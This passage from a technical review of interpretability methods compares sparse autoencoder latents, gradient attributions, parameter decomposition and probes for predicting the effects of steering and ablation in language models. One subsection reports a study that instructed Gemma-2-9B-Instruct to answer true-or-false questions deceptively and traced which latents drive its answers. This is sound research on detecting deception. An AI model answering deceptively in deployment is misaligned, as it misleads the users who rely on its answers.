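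Removing one of the two latents leaves (5, 8.7) or (5, −8.7). The large second coordinate was not in the original activations and may badly disrupt the model. Both latents therefore look very important, although neither represents anything on its own.

The study ranked latents by how much removing each one increased the model's loss. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. To correct this, the researchers removed the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

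Across the whole dictionary, sharing stayed between 44% and 68%, so the correction makes the importance ranking more reliable but does not remove seed dependence in general. For an existing SAE, excluding latents that point partly along the dominant direction from the ranking worked about as well. A penalty on the latents' values also helped, because it favors the single latent in the example, with a value of 10, over the pair, with a total value of 20. In GPT-2, this penalty raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%.

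The choice of tokens can matter as much as these changes to training. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

### Are attribution-based methods more stable?

Nobody seems to have run comparable tests on the attribution-based methods that split neurons. In their main experiments, Dreyer and colleagues varied the network and the number of clusters, but not the reference images or the random start of k-means. *DUNE* reports that repeated runs on the same data gave very similar sub-units, but this doesn't show whether different inputs would also give similar sub-units. One could test this by splitting the same neurons with each half of the dataset and comparing the results.

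There is some evidence about related uses of gradients. Braun and colleagues' plain end-to-end SAEs also depended on the seed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested ranking the latents of ordinary SAEs by attribution. The table shows how many of the top 50 latents had a match in another run, before and after correcting for the dominant direction.

| Model | Ranked by removal | Ranked by gradient times activation | Ranked by integrated gradients |
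|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% → 73% | 12.5% → 83.5% | 7% → 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% → 94.5% | 17% → 93% | 11% → 96.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% → 93.5% | 45.5% → 63% | 34% → 86.5% |

Attributions gave no general protection against the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, the ranking by removal was already reproducible, but the attribution rankings were not.

Méloux and colleagues used attributions to pick out a circuit for each task, then repeated this on 100 resampled versions of the dataset to see how much the circuit changed. They measured agreement by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Circuits were more stable across newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts, with averages of about 0.8.

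A better attribution method may make the results less dependent on the inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested CEAP, a method whose circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those from a common method based on integrated gradients. The paper also found that differently worded prompts activate different circuits in the model, so it analyzes them separately.

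Circuits are a harsh test because a tiny change in a connection's score can decide whether it is included. Averages over a cluster of images have no such cutoff and could be more stable. These results are a reason to test attribution-based directions on new inputs, but they don't show that the directions would fail.

### Reading a latent's role from the weights

Researchers usually work out what a latent means by looking at the texts that activate it, which adds another dependence on inputs. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead compare a latent's weights with the weights of the language model around it. They make four calculations, none of which needs any text:

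- **Input tokens.** They multiply the latent's encoder weights by the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. High scores show which tokens tend to activate the latent.
- **Output tokens.** Like Olmo and colleagues, they multiply the latent's direction by the model's output weights to see which next tokens it promotes.
- **Queries.** They multiply the direction by the query weights of the next attention layer. This shows how the latent changes what a token looks for in the rest of the text.
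- **Keys.** They multiply the direction by the key weights, which shows how the latent changes the attention that other tokens pay to this one.

One latent in Gemma-2-9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". By the researchers' standard, about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens like this. This share depends heavily on the cutoffs. For Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 50% with the loosest to 10% with the strictest. The pattern across layers was much more stable. In Llama-3.1-8B, latents tied to input tokens were common in the early layers, and latents tied to output tokens became more common later.

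The query and key calculations can reveal roles that don't appear in a list of tokens. Some latents mainly affect where the next layer attends, and their directions don't have to match any recognizable group of words.

The results still depend on inputs because the SAE learned its latents from activations. Reading the weights can't recover a feature that was missing from the SAE's training data. If the SAE merged two features that always occurred together, the weights describe the merged latent, although its list of tokens may show that it is a mixture.

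The effect of a latent also depends on what else is active. The model rescales the whole activation vector before later components use it, while Liu and Deng rescale each latent's direction separately. If a latent adds a component of length 2, that component is a fifth as long as an activation vector of length 10 but only a twentieth as long as one of length 40. We can't tell from the weights alone which case applies.

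The researchers also needed prompts to check their predictions. They removed latents that promote coherent groups of tokens and measured the effect on the text that activates each latent most strongly. Removing a latent typically changed the model's score for that latent's top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most about 0.13 for removing other latents active at the same place. The comparison latents had directions of similar length, but the researchers did not match them for activation strength. Because the latents under study were at their peak activation, the gap could be much smaller on ordinary text.

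## When do attributions give a wrong account?

Gradient-based attributions go wrong when a network's response to a change differs from what the local gradient predicts. The response may level off, jump, or depend on what else is active. A method that builds directions from these attributions can miss a direction the network relies on, or merge two separate causes into one.

### When either of two causes is enough

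Suppose an output depends on two neurons but can't exceed 1:

y = min(1, a₁ + a₂)

If both neurons have an activation of 1, their sum is 2 and y is 1. A small change to either neuron leaves y at 1, so both derivatives are zero. This is called saturation, and different ways of scoring the neurons give different answers:

| Score | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 |
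| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in y after removing only this neuron | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in y after removing this neuron when the other is already gone | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives 0.5 to each because the sum reaches 1 halfway along the path from zero, so the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second.

Removing both neurons takes y from 1 to 0, so scores of zero for both are misleading. The scores of 0.5 add up to this change, but they don't show that either neuron is enough on its own to keep y at 1. An output of 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ would give the same scores, yet removing one neuron would halve it.

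PRCA picks the directions with the largest average relevance. If every input looked like this one, PRCA with plain gradients would ignore both neurons. With integrated gradients, its top direction would be (0.71, 0.71), with a relevance of 1. This direction predicts y well, but it merges the two neurons even if they represent unrelated features. A method that tests neurons by removing them one at a time would classify both as unnecessary, but removing both would reduce y to 0.

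Partial saturation also causes large errors. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which is 0.993 when x is 1. Gradient times activation gives x a score of only 0.034, about 30 times too low. Integrated gradients corrects this if it uses enough steps along the path, but a single step at the actual input gives the same score as gradient times activation.

Saturation is mainly a problem for downstream scores, which are computed through many later layers. It has little effect on PURE's upstream scores, because PURE computes them for strongly active ReLU neurons, and a ReLU doesn't level off as its input grows.

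### Saturated attention

Attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, often saturates. An attention head gives each token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If there are two tokens and the first scores 6 higher than the second, the first token's weight is 0.998. If its score then falls by 6, its weight drops to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.015.

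Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied how often such errors hide important components. Their reference was activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt and runs the model again. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, testing every neuron at every position would take 2.7 billion runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

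estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂t/∂a

where a is the activation on the original prompt and a′ is its value on the other one. In the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B, this missed many important components, especially in attention.

The researchers fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, the estimate would then start from the true drop of 0.5. The fix greatly reduced the number of missed components and took less compute than two extra forward passes.

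The softmax can also hide a token's influence because attention weights must add up to 1. If one token loses attention, other tokens gain it, and they may supply the same information. As with the two neurons above, changing one cause at a time then makes both look unimportant. *GIM* (2025) describes this compensation as a form of self-repair and shows that it can distort gradients too.

Averaging gradients along a path can make a large difference. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked attention heads and MLPs in language models, and gave a ranking a higher score if its top components preserved more of the model's performance. On four arithmetic tasks, integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, while gradient times activation scored 0.14 on all four. We would expect this gap if saturation caused the low scores, though the comparison doesn't show that it did.

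### Effects that cancel

A neuron can raise the output along one path and lower it along another. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to a score directly and subtracts 9 through a later layer, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the second path's effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is 90% too low.

Kramár and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia-12B. Of the three neurons whose effects were most underestimated, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The paper's fix, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 10, so the neuron no longer looks unimportant. GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, and its average doesn't accurately measure the total effect. It is meant to list candidates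 for activation patching, which can remove false alarms with little compute but can't find neurons missing from the list.

Even with both repairs, the method is not guaranteed to find every important component. The researchers suggest patching random groups of the components it left out. If patching these groups rarely changes the output much, one can put a statistical limit on how important any missed component could be.

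Effects can also cancel between inputs. If a neuron raises a score by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the rest, its average attribution is zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute values of the effects. PRCA keeps the signs, so it would give no relevance to a direction whose effects cancel in this way.

### Neurons that are silent

Gradient times activation gives zero to every neuron with an activation of zero, even if the output depends on that neuron being inactive. Suppose the score for "empty road" is 1 − car, where car is the activation of a car neuron. When there is no car, the activation is 0 and the score is 1, but the neuron's attribution is 0 × (−1) = 0. Integrated gradients would give the neuron (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 if the baseline were a photograph of a car, for which the neuron's activation is 1.

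A ReLU that is off also blocks the gradient to everything below it. Consider a neuron for cats that a dog's snout suppresses:

n = ReLU(2 × whiskers − 3 × snout)

For a dog with both activations at 1, the weighted sum is −1 and n is 0. Without the snout, n would be 2. But the derivative of n with respect to each input is zero, so the snout's attribution is zero even though it keeps the neuron off.

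Using only images that strongly activate the neuron doesn't help, because snouts are absent from nearly all of them. Upstream scores therefore identify what makes a neuron fire but miss most of what prevents it from firing. When a weight contributes nothing in any cluster, *DUNE* divides it equally among the sub-units. If the neuron also responded to cars, its car sub-unit would get half of the negative weight for snouts, even though that weight may only serve to distinguish cats from dogs.

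### Changes too large for a linear estimate

A gradient describes a small change, but removing or steering a direction can be a large one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, separate the true effect of a change δ into the gradient's estimate, a correction for curvature, and a remainder:

true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here g is the gradient and H is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. If the output is a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the linear estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Adding it brings the estimate to 8, which is exact.

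Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded, not from the component being changed. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang conclude that repairs limited to one step, such as recomputing the softmax, are incomplete, but they didn't test the corrected method of Kramár and colleagues.

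They compared attribution patching with their own correction, both in one step and in five smaller steps along the path. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to predict which of two people a sentence refers to next.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller corrections | Integrated gradients |
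|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

On Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that a single correction overshot and made the estimate worse. On factual questions, every method's estimates were still far off.

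Integrated gradients did surprisingly badly on some tasks. Because of completeness, it should give the exact effect of replacing the original activation if it takes enough steps along the path to the new one. Yet on Pythia-410M, the error was no smaller with about 40 steps than with ten. Some of the reported error may therefore have another cause, such as the estimates and the reference measuring different things.

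In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Dividing the curvature correction by the linear estimate gives a warning score, which was 1.32 for this head, above the suggested limit of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, 89% of the components with errors above 50% scored above this limit, but only 36% of the components flagged had such errors. The score is useful for deciding what to check, but a flagged attribution may still be right.

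### The target, the baseline and the rule

An attribution can also mislead when its target differs slightly from what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose a language model is asked to name the country that Barcelona is in, and one neuron adds 2 to the scores of both "Spain" and "France" but doesn't affect the score of "China". If the target is the score for "Spain" minus the score for "France", the neuron's attribution is zero. If the target is "Spain" minus "China", it is 2. The neuron may represent "European country", but its effect shows up only with the second target. Using the log-probability of "Spain" as the target avoids having to choose a wrong answer for comparison, but Kramár and colleagues point out that this target is less linear, which may make gradient estimates less accurate.

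The baseline matters in the same way, as it did for the whiskers and fur scores. Zhang and colleagues describe how eight common methods all approximate a network near an input with a simpler function, and differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the error. Two of these methods can therefore disagree about the same prediction even if neither contains a mistake.

Some methods also change the rule for passing scores backwards. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. This makes cleaner pictures, but the result is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes.

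*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps, which show the attribution of each pixel, depend on what a network has learned. It compared maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after its weights were replaced with random ones. The maps from plain gradients changed a great deal, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed. Guided backpropagation was acting much like an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using the network.

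With random weights, the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, because both methods multiply by the input. But the signs of the scores had changed so much that the correlation with the original maps fell to about zero.

This could affect PURE too, since its scores include the activations of the layer below. With random weights, its attribution vectors would still reflect which neurons were active, and clustering might still separate cats from cars. Replacing the neuron's weights with random ones before clustering would show how much of PURE's success depends on the real weights.

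Later work questioned how much the original test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if an image contains only one object, attributions for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. They made images with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object in the trained network and both objects in the random one, so it passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave gradients unmodified respond to random weights. Passing the test is therefore a weak requirement, and failing it may partly reflect the choice of images.

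### When a change swaps the active latents

TopK SAEs add another source of error because a latent can enter or leave the set of K active latents very suddenly. Suppose K is 2 and three latents have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9 before the selection. The SAE keeps the first two, so their values are 5, 3 and 0. If a change in an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2, the third latent takes its place:

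| | First latent | Second latent | Third latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Predicted with the old selection | 5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Actual values after the change | 5 | 0 | 2.9 |

Attribution graphs use gradients to predict how changing a latent in one layer affects the latents in the next, but they normally assume that the same latents stay active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often this assumption fails in five pairs of public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Latents that became active or inactive accounted for most of the total change.

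To fix this, one can predict the new score of every latent, including the inactive ones, and then select the top K again. For one pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M, this lowered the typical error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. The usual method had an error of only 0.075 for a pair of ReLU SAEs, which don't limit the number of active latents, so the problem comes mainly from the TopK rule.

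Small changes caused much smaller errors. When Li reduced a latent by 10% instead of removing it, the selection changed in at most a quarter of cases and both methods had errors below 0.03. When all 16 active latents in the Pythia-70M pair were removed, reselection had a slightly larger error than the usual method (0.670 against 0.631), because the gradient no longer predicted the scores well. Integrated gradients with reselection kept the error at or below 0.124.

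However, better predictions of the latents did not give better predictions of the model's output. Li put the predicted latents back into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for verbs that agree with their subjects. The average error was 0.285 with reselection and 0.146 without it, while predicting no change gave 0.237. When one latent replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the model's activations do. In the model, the SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess, but the test kept that error fixed. An attribution graph can therefore correctly identify which latents switch on and still exaggerate their effect on the model's output.

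Someone who only needs the new latent values can also rerun the model, which was faster than reselection for every number of changes Li timed on a data-center GPU.

### Splitting weights without attributions

Researchers who no longer trust attributions can use parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights instead of its activations, so each part is a piece of the computation. The parts should add up to the original weights, as the sub-units in *DUNE* do, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input.

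*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how important each part is, keeps the k parts with the highest scores, and trains them to reproduce the network's output on their own. Calculating the importance exactly would require running the network with every combination of parts removed, which is over a million runs for 20 parts. The researchers tested APD only on toy models whose true mechanisms they knew.

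Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, gave three reasons for replacing APD. Every part took up as much memory as the whole network, the results depended heavily on k, and gradient attributions are often poor estimates of a part's real importance. In the saturation example, APD would give an attribution of zero to two parts that supply a₁ and a₂, and could leave out both.

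Their method, SPD, learns how far it can reduce each part without changing the output. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along another.
2. Have a small auxiliary network give each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input.
3. Multiply each part by a random number between its g and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while a part with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount.
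4. Train the parts and the auxiliary networks so that the output stays the same, with a penalty on high values of g.

If both parts in the saturation example had an importance of 0, their random multipliers would add up to less than 1 half the time, and y would be too low. Training would therefore have to raise at least one of the importances. Values of 1 and 0 would work, since one part is enough, and so would 0.5 and 0.5, the values integrated gradients gives. The method avoids dropping both parts, but there is still no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

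SPD recovered the known mechanisms more accurately than APD. In toy models of superposition, SPD's parts had almost exactly the right directions and lengths, while APD's were about 10% too short. SPD also worked on two kinds of model where APD had failed or had difficulty. But SPD removed the attributions, removed k, and changed the form of the parts, so we can't tell how much each change helped. In one model where the two methods disagreed about the mechanisms, Bushnaq and colleagues blame APD's mistake on a bad choice of k.

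*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor called VPD to a full language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split 24 weight matrices into parts, about 10,000 of which remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these at each token.

VPD shrinks the supposedly unnecessary parts at random and also searches for the combinations that do the most damage. The researchers explain the need for this search with a fake decomposition that has one part for every training example. Each part reproduces the right output when all the others are removed, so the decomposition looks perfect, although it is just a lookup table. Requiring the output to stay right whichever other parts are shrunk rules this out. The same requirement also catches parts that cancel. If y = a₁ − a₂ and both are 1, removing both leaves y unchanged,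 but removing only one changes it, so VPD should treat both as necessary.

The table shows how well the split model predicts text. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts present | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
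| Unnecessary parts removed | 2.94 | 12% |

The small differences in loss therefore correspond to a lot of training. The split also fails under a long search for harmful combinations. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Some parts that VPD labels unnecessary must therefore still matter in certain combinations. The researchers would like the method to be more robust, but they doubt that it should withstand every possible combination.

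Learned scores have also done well without splitting the weights. In *Matryoshka attribution*, a learned ranking of attention heads and MLPs scored about 2.0 on average, against about 1.2 for integrated gradients. Two older methods that also learn which components to keep did little better than integrated gradients, so learning the scores is not enough by itself.

Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradient attributions in parameter decomposition, to trace how the parts influence one another after VPD has found them. They acknowledge that these attributions tend to be too low where the influence passes through a saturated softmax.

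## Which better predicts what happens when a direction is changed?

Attributions usually predict the effect of changing a direction better than activation statistics do, especially when the change is small. Most of the evidence comes from SAEs that learned their latents from activations alone, so it concerns how to choose among existing directions rather than how to find good ones.

An SAE has thousands of latents, and researchers who want to change a behavior usually start with the latents whose activations vary with it. Guo and colleagues show how this can mislead. They ranked latents in Gemma-2-9B with FDFI, a statistical method that measures how much each latent helps predict the probability of the right answer, while allowing for correlations between latents. Given the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Removing the top-ranked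 latent raised this only to 35.3%. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both effects closely. The researchers picked this example using a rule that required attribution to do well on the task, so the example doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Two functions that fit the same data

In the earlier example, apples and leaves always appeared with the same strength, so two functions gave the same output on every photograph:

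f = apples + leaves

g = 3 × apples − leaves

| Apples, leaves | Observed in the data? | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 3 | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 3 | No | 5 | 3 |

The last row shows the effect of starting at (2, 2) and steering leaves up by 1. The output rises by 1 if the network computes f and falls by 1 if it computes g. No correlation, average or classifier based on the observed activations and outputs can distinguish f from g. The function f + t × (apples − leaves) fits the data for any number t, and steering then changes the output by 1 − t, which can also be any number. As before, the gradient distinguishes these functions.

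Guo and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever part of the average change lies outside the directions along which the observed activations differ. The proof assumes that one can't rule out functions like g in advance. In their data, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering change lay outside these directions.

That figure is so high partly because the comparisons were limited to prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven evaluation prompts per group. Eleven points can differ along at most ten directions, while the layers had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions for each token. Larger groups would cover more directions. The proof also concerns only what the data can determine, so activation statistics could still predict effects well in practice.

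### Why a probe and a gradient disagree

A correlation can rank latents, but it doesn't predict how much the output will change. Guo and colleagues therefore used a linear probe, which fits a straight line to the data. It relates the amount of a latent's direction present at the last token to the log-probability of the right answer. Multiplying the line's slope by the size of the change gives the probe's prediction. The attribution is instead

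attribution = average of Δ · g

where Δ is the change to the activations on a prompt and g is the gradient of the log-probability on that prompt. Steering adds the same Δ on every prompt. In ablation, Δ depends on how active the latent was.

The paper proves that the difference between the two predictions always splits exactly into three terms:

probe − attribution = curvature + omitted variable − covariance

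The table gives an example of each, based on the examples in the paper. In each row, the two possible inputs are equally common, and I compare the predictions with the actual average effect.

| Term | Activations | Output | Change | Probe | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 0.1 to x | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Omitted variable | x and y are always equal | y | Add 0.1 to x | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
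| Covariance | x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The first row shows the effect of curvature, which the paper calls a Stein residual. The probe fits a line through the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with a slope of 1, but the curve's slope at both points is 3. In the second row, the probe attributes an effect of y to x, because x and y always change together in its data.

The covariance term arises when the size of the change and the gradient vary together. In the third row, ablation changes only the input where x is 2, where the gradient is also largest. The probe gives the right value here, but the attribution is twice as large as it should be because the curve flattens as x falls to 0. So a gap between the two does not always mean the probe is wrong.

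In the real models, the curvature and omitted-variable terms were both large, with typical sizes between 41% and 92% of the probe's slope. Variables are omitted partly because the probe reads only the last token, while ablation removes a latent from every token except the first. If a latent is active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts no change. This happened for roughly 30% of the latents that FDFI selected in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, even though their attributions were not negligible.

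### Predicting steering and ablation

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms, adding numbers and working out which person a sentence refers to. The researchers selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others.

The steering test used the latents with the largest probe slopes and moved the activations a small distance along each one's direction. In all 380 cases, the attribution was closer to the actual effect than the probe was, and it was typically within about 0.1% of that effect. The probe's slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

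This test strongly favors attributions because an attribution is, by definition, the effect of the intervention as its size approaches zero, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. The close match mainly confirms that the steps were small enough. The probe instead measures how activations and outputs vary together across prompts.

Ablation is a more informative test because it removes all of a latent's activity. The table shows how often each method predicted the correct sign when removing one latent had some effect. It also shows the average size of each method's errors, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

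| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Error, gradient | Error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's signs look worse than guessing because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. They also tried probes that average over all the prompt's tokens, and these almost never predicted no change. Their signs matched the attribution's for about 46% to 84% of latents, depending on the model and the type of average. Since the attribution usually has the correct sign, a fairer probe would probably score well above the figures in the table but still below the gradient.

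### Choosing which latents to change

A researcher may care more about finding the latents with the largest effects than about the exact size of each effect. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues ranked the latents that FDFI had selected and checked whether the top-ranked one had the largest steering effect per unit of change. The table shows how often it did for three step sizes. The small step is one standard deviation of the latent's activation, and the other two are one and five times its highest activation.

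| Ranked by | Small step | Highest activation | Five times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe slope | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Random choice, expected | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Attribution predicts the effects of small steps well and is still useful at a latent's highest activation. At five times that level, it does little better than chance, as one would expect from a linear estimate.

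The researchers also chose sets of up to ten latents per task and removed each set on prompts not used for the attribution-based selection. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations. They also had larger average effects than sets chosen by the difference between class averages in 24 combinations, and than sets chosen by FDFI in 23. The overall advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear, and in Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had larger effects on average.

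Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers built the sets. They chose the attribution set so that its signed effects had the largest possible sum. The other rules ignored signs. If one latent raises the answer's log-probability by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, both could correlate strongly with the log-probability, but removing both would leave it unchanged. A fairer test would restrict the other rules to latents whose effects all have the same sign.

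The sets with the largest probe slopes also did badly because many of their latents were rarely active on the test prompts, so removing them changed little. But even after dividing each effect by the size of the change to the activations, attribution sets did better than sets based on correlation, the rank test or probe slope.

### A probe for true and false statements

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared probes and gradients on a different task. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively, then asked it whether factual statements were true or false. They made two rankings of an SAE's latents, one by how closely each latent's direction lined up with the weights of a truth probe, and one by a gradient-based measure of how strongly the latent affected the model's preference for "True" over "False".

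Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 latents that ranked high in both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed about 1%. The gap was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

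Much of the probe ranking's weakness may come from ignoring how active the latents are. Removing an inactive latent does nothing, even if its direction matches the probe well. Removing 16 latents chosen using both the probe's weights and the latents' activations changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 13% for the 16 shared latents. The first selection required no gradients from the language model.

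Removing the shared latents also did not improve accuracy in a test with 800 statements. It changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

### Latents for reading and latents for writing

Some latents mainly detect things in the text, while others mainly influence what the model writes next. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both roles in Gemma 2 models. Like Olmo and colleagues, they used the model's output weights to find the tokens that each latent's direction promotes most, and kept the top 20. They then computed two numbers:

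- **Input score.** This is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also among these 20.
- **Output score.** They strongly amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and take whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. The score is the increase in (1 − r/V) × p, where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability.

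One latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for words like "primary", but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair". Amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores tended to be high in the first half of the model, and output scores in the last third. In between, both scores were usually low, so many latents there may affect the output in ways that a list of tokens can't capture.

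Keeping only latents with an output score above 0.9 roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the expected tokens. This result is partly circular, because the output score measures almost the same thing on another prompt. Arad and colleagues therefore also used AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text on whether it expresses a concept, reads fluently and follows instructions.

| Gemma-2-9B, AxBench score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
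|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as the benchmark first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering the latents raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 compared with the researchers' own unfiltered results. The two- to threefold improvement the paper reports is relative to the benchmark's original figures. Filtering leaves out concepts whose latents have low scores, so it doesn't help someone who needs to steer toward one of those concepts.

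The output score comes from an intervention and uses no backward pass. These results therefore support measuring a latent's effect on the output, and gradients are only one way to estimate that effect. Olmo and colleagues' steering results with gradient SAEs support the same conclusion.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that, across several methods and tasks, choosing latents only by how strongly their activations correlate with a behavior is not the best way to steer. But it found that latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction tend to steer comparably well, whereas removing such latents did little in the truth test. Both findings can hold because steering can add a latent's direction even where the latent is inactive, while ablation can only remove existing activity.

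### One latent, different effects

A latent's effect can also change from one text to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a latent always has the same kind of effect, these changes should point in nearly the same direction, even if their sizes differ.

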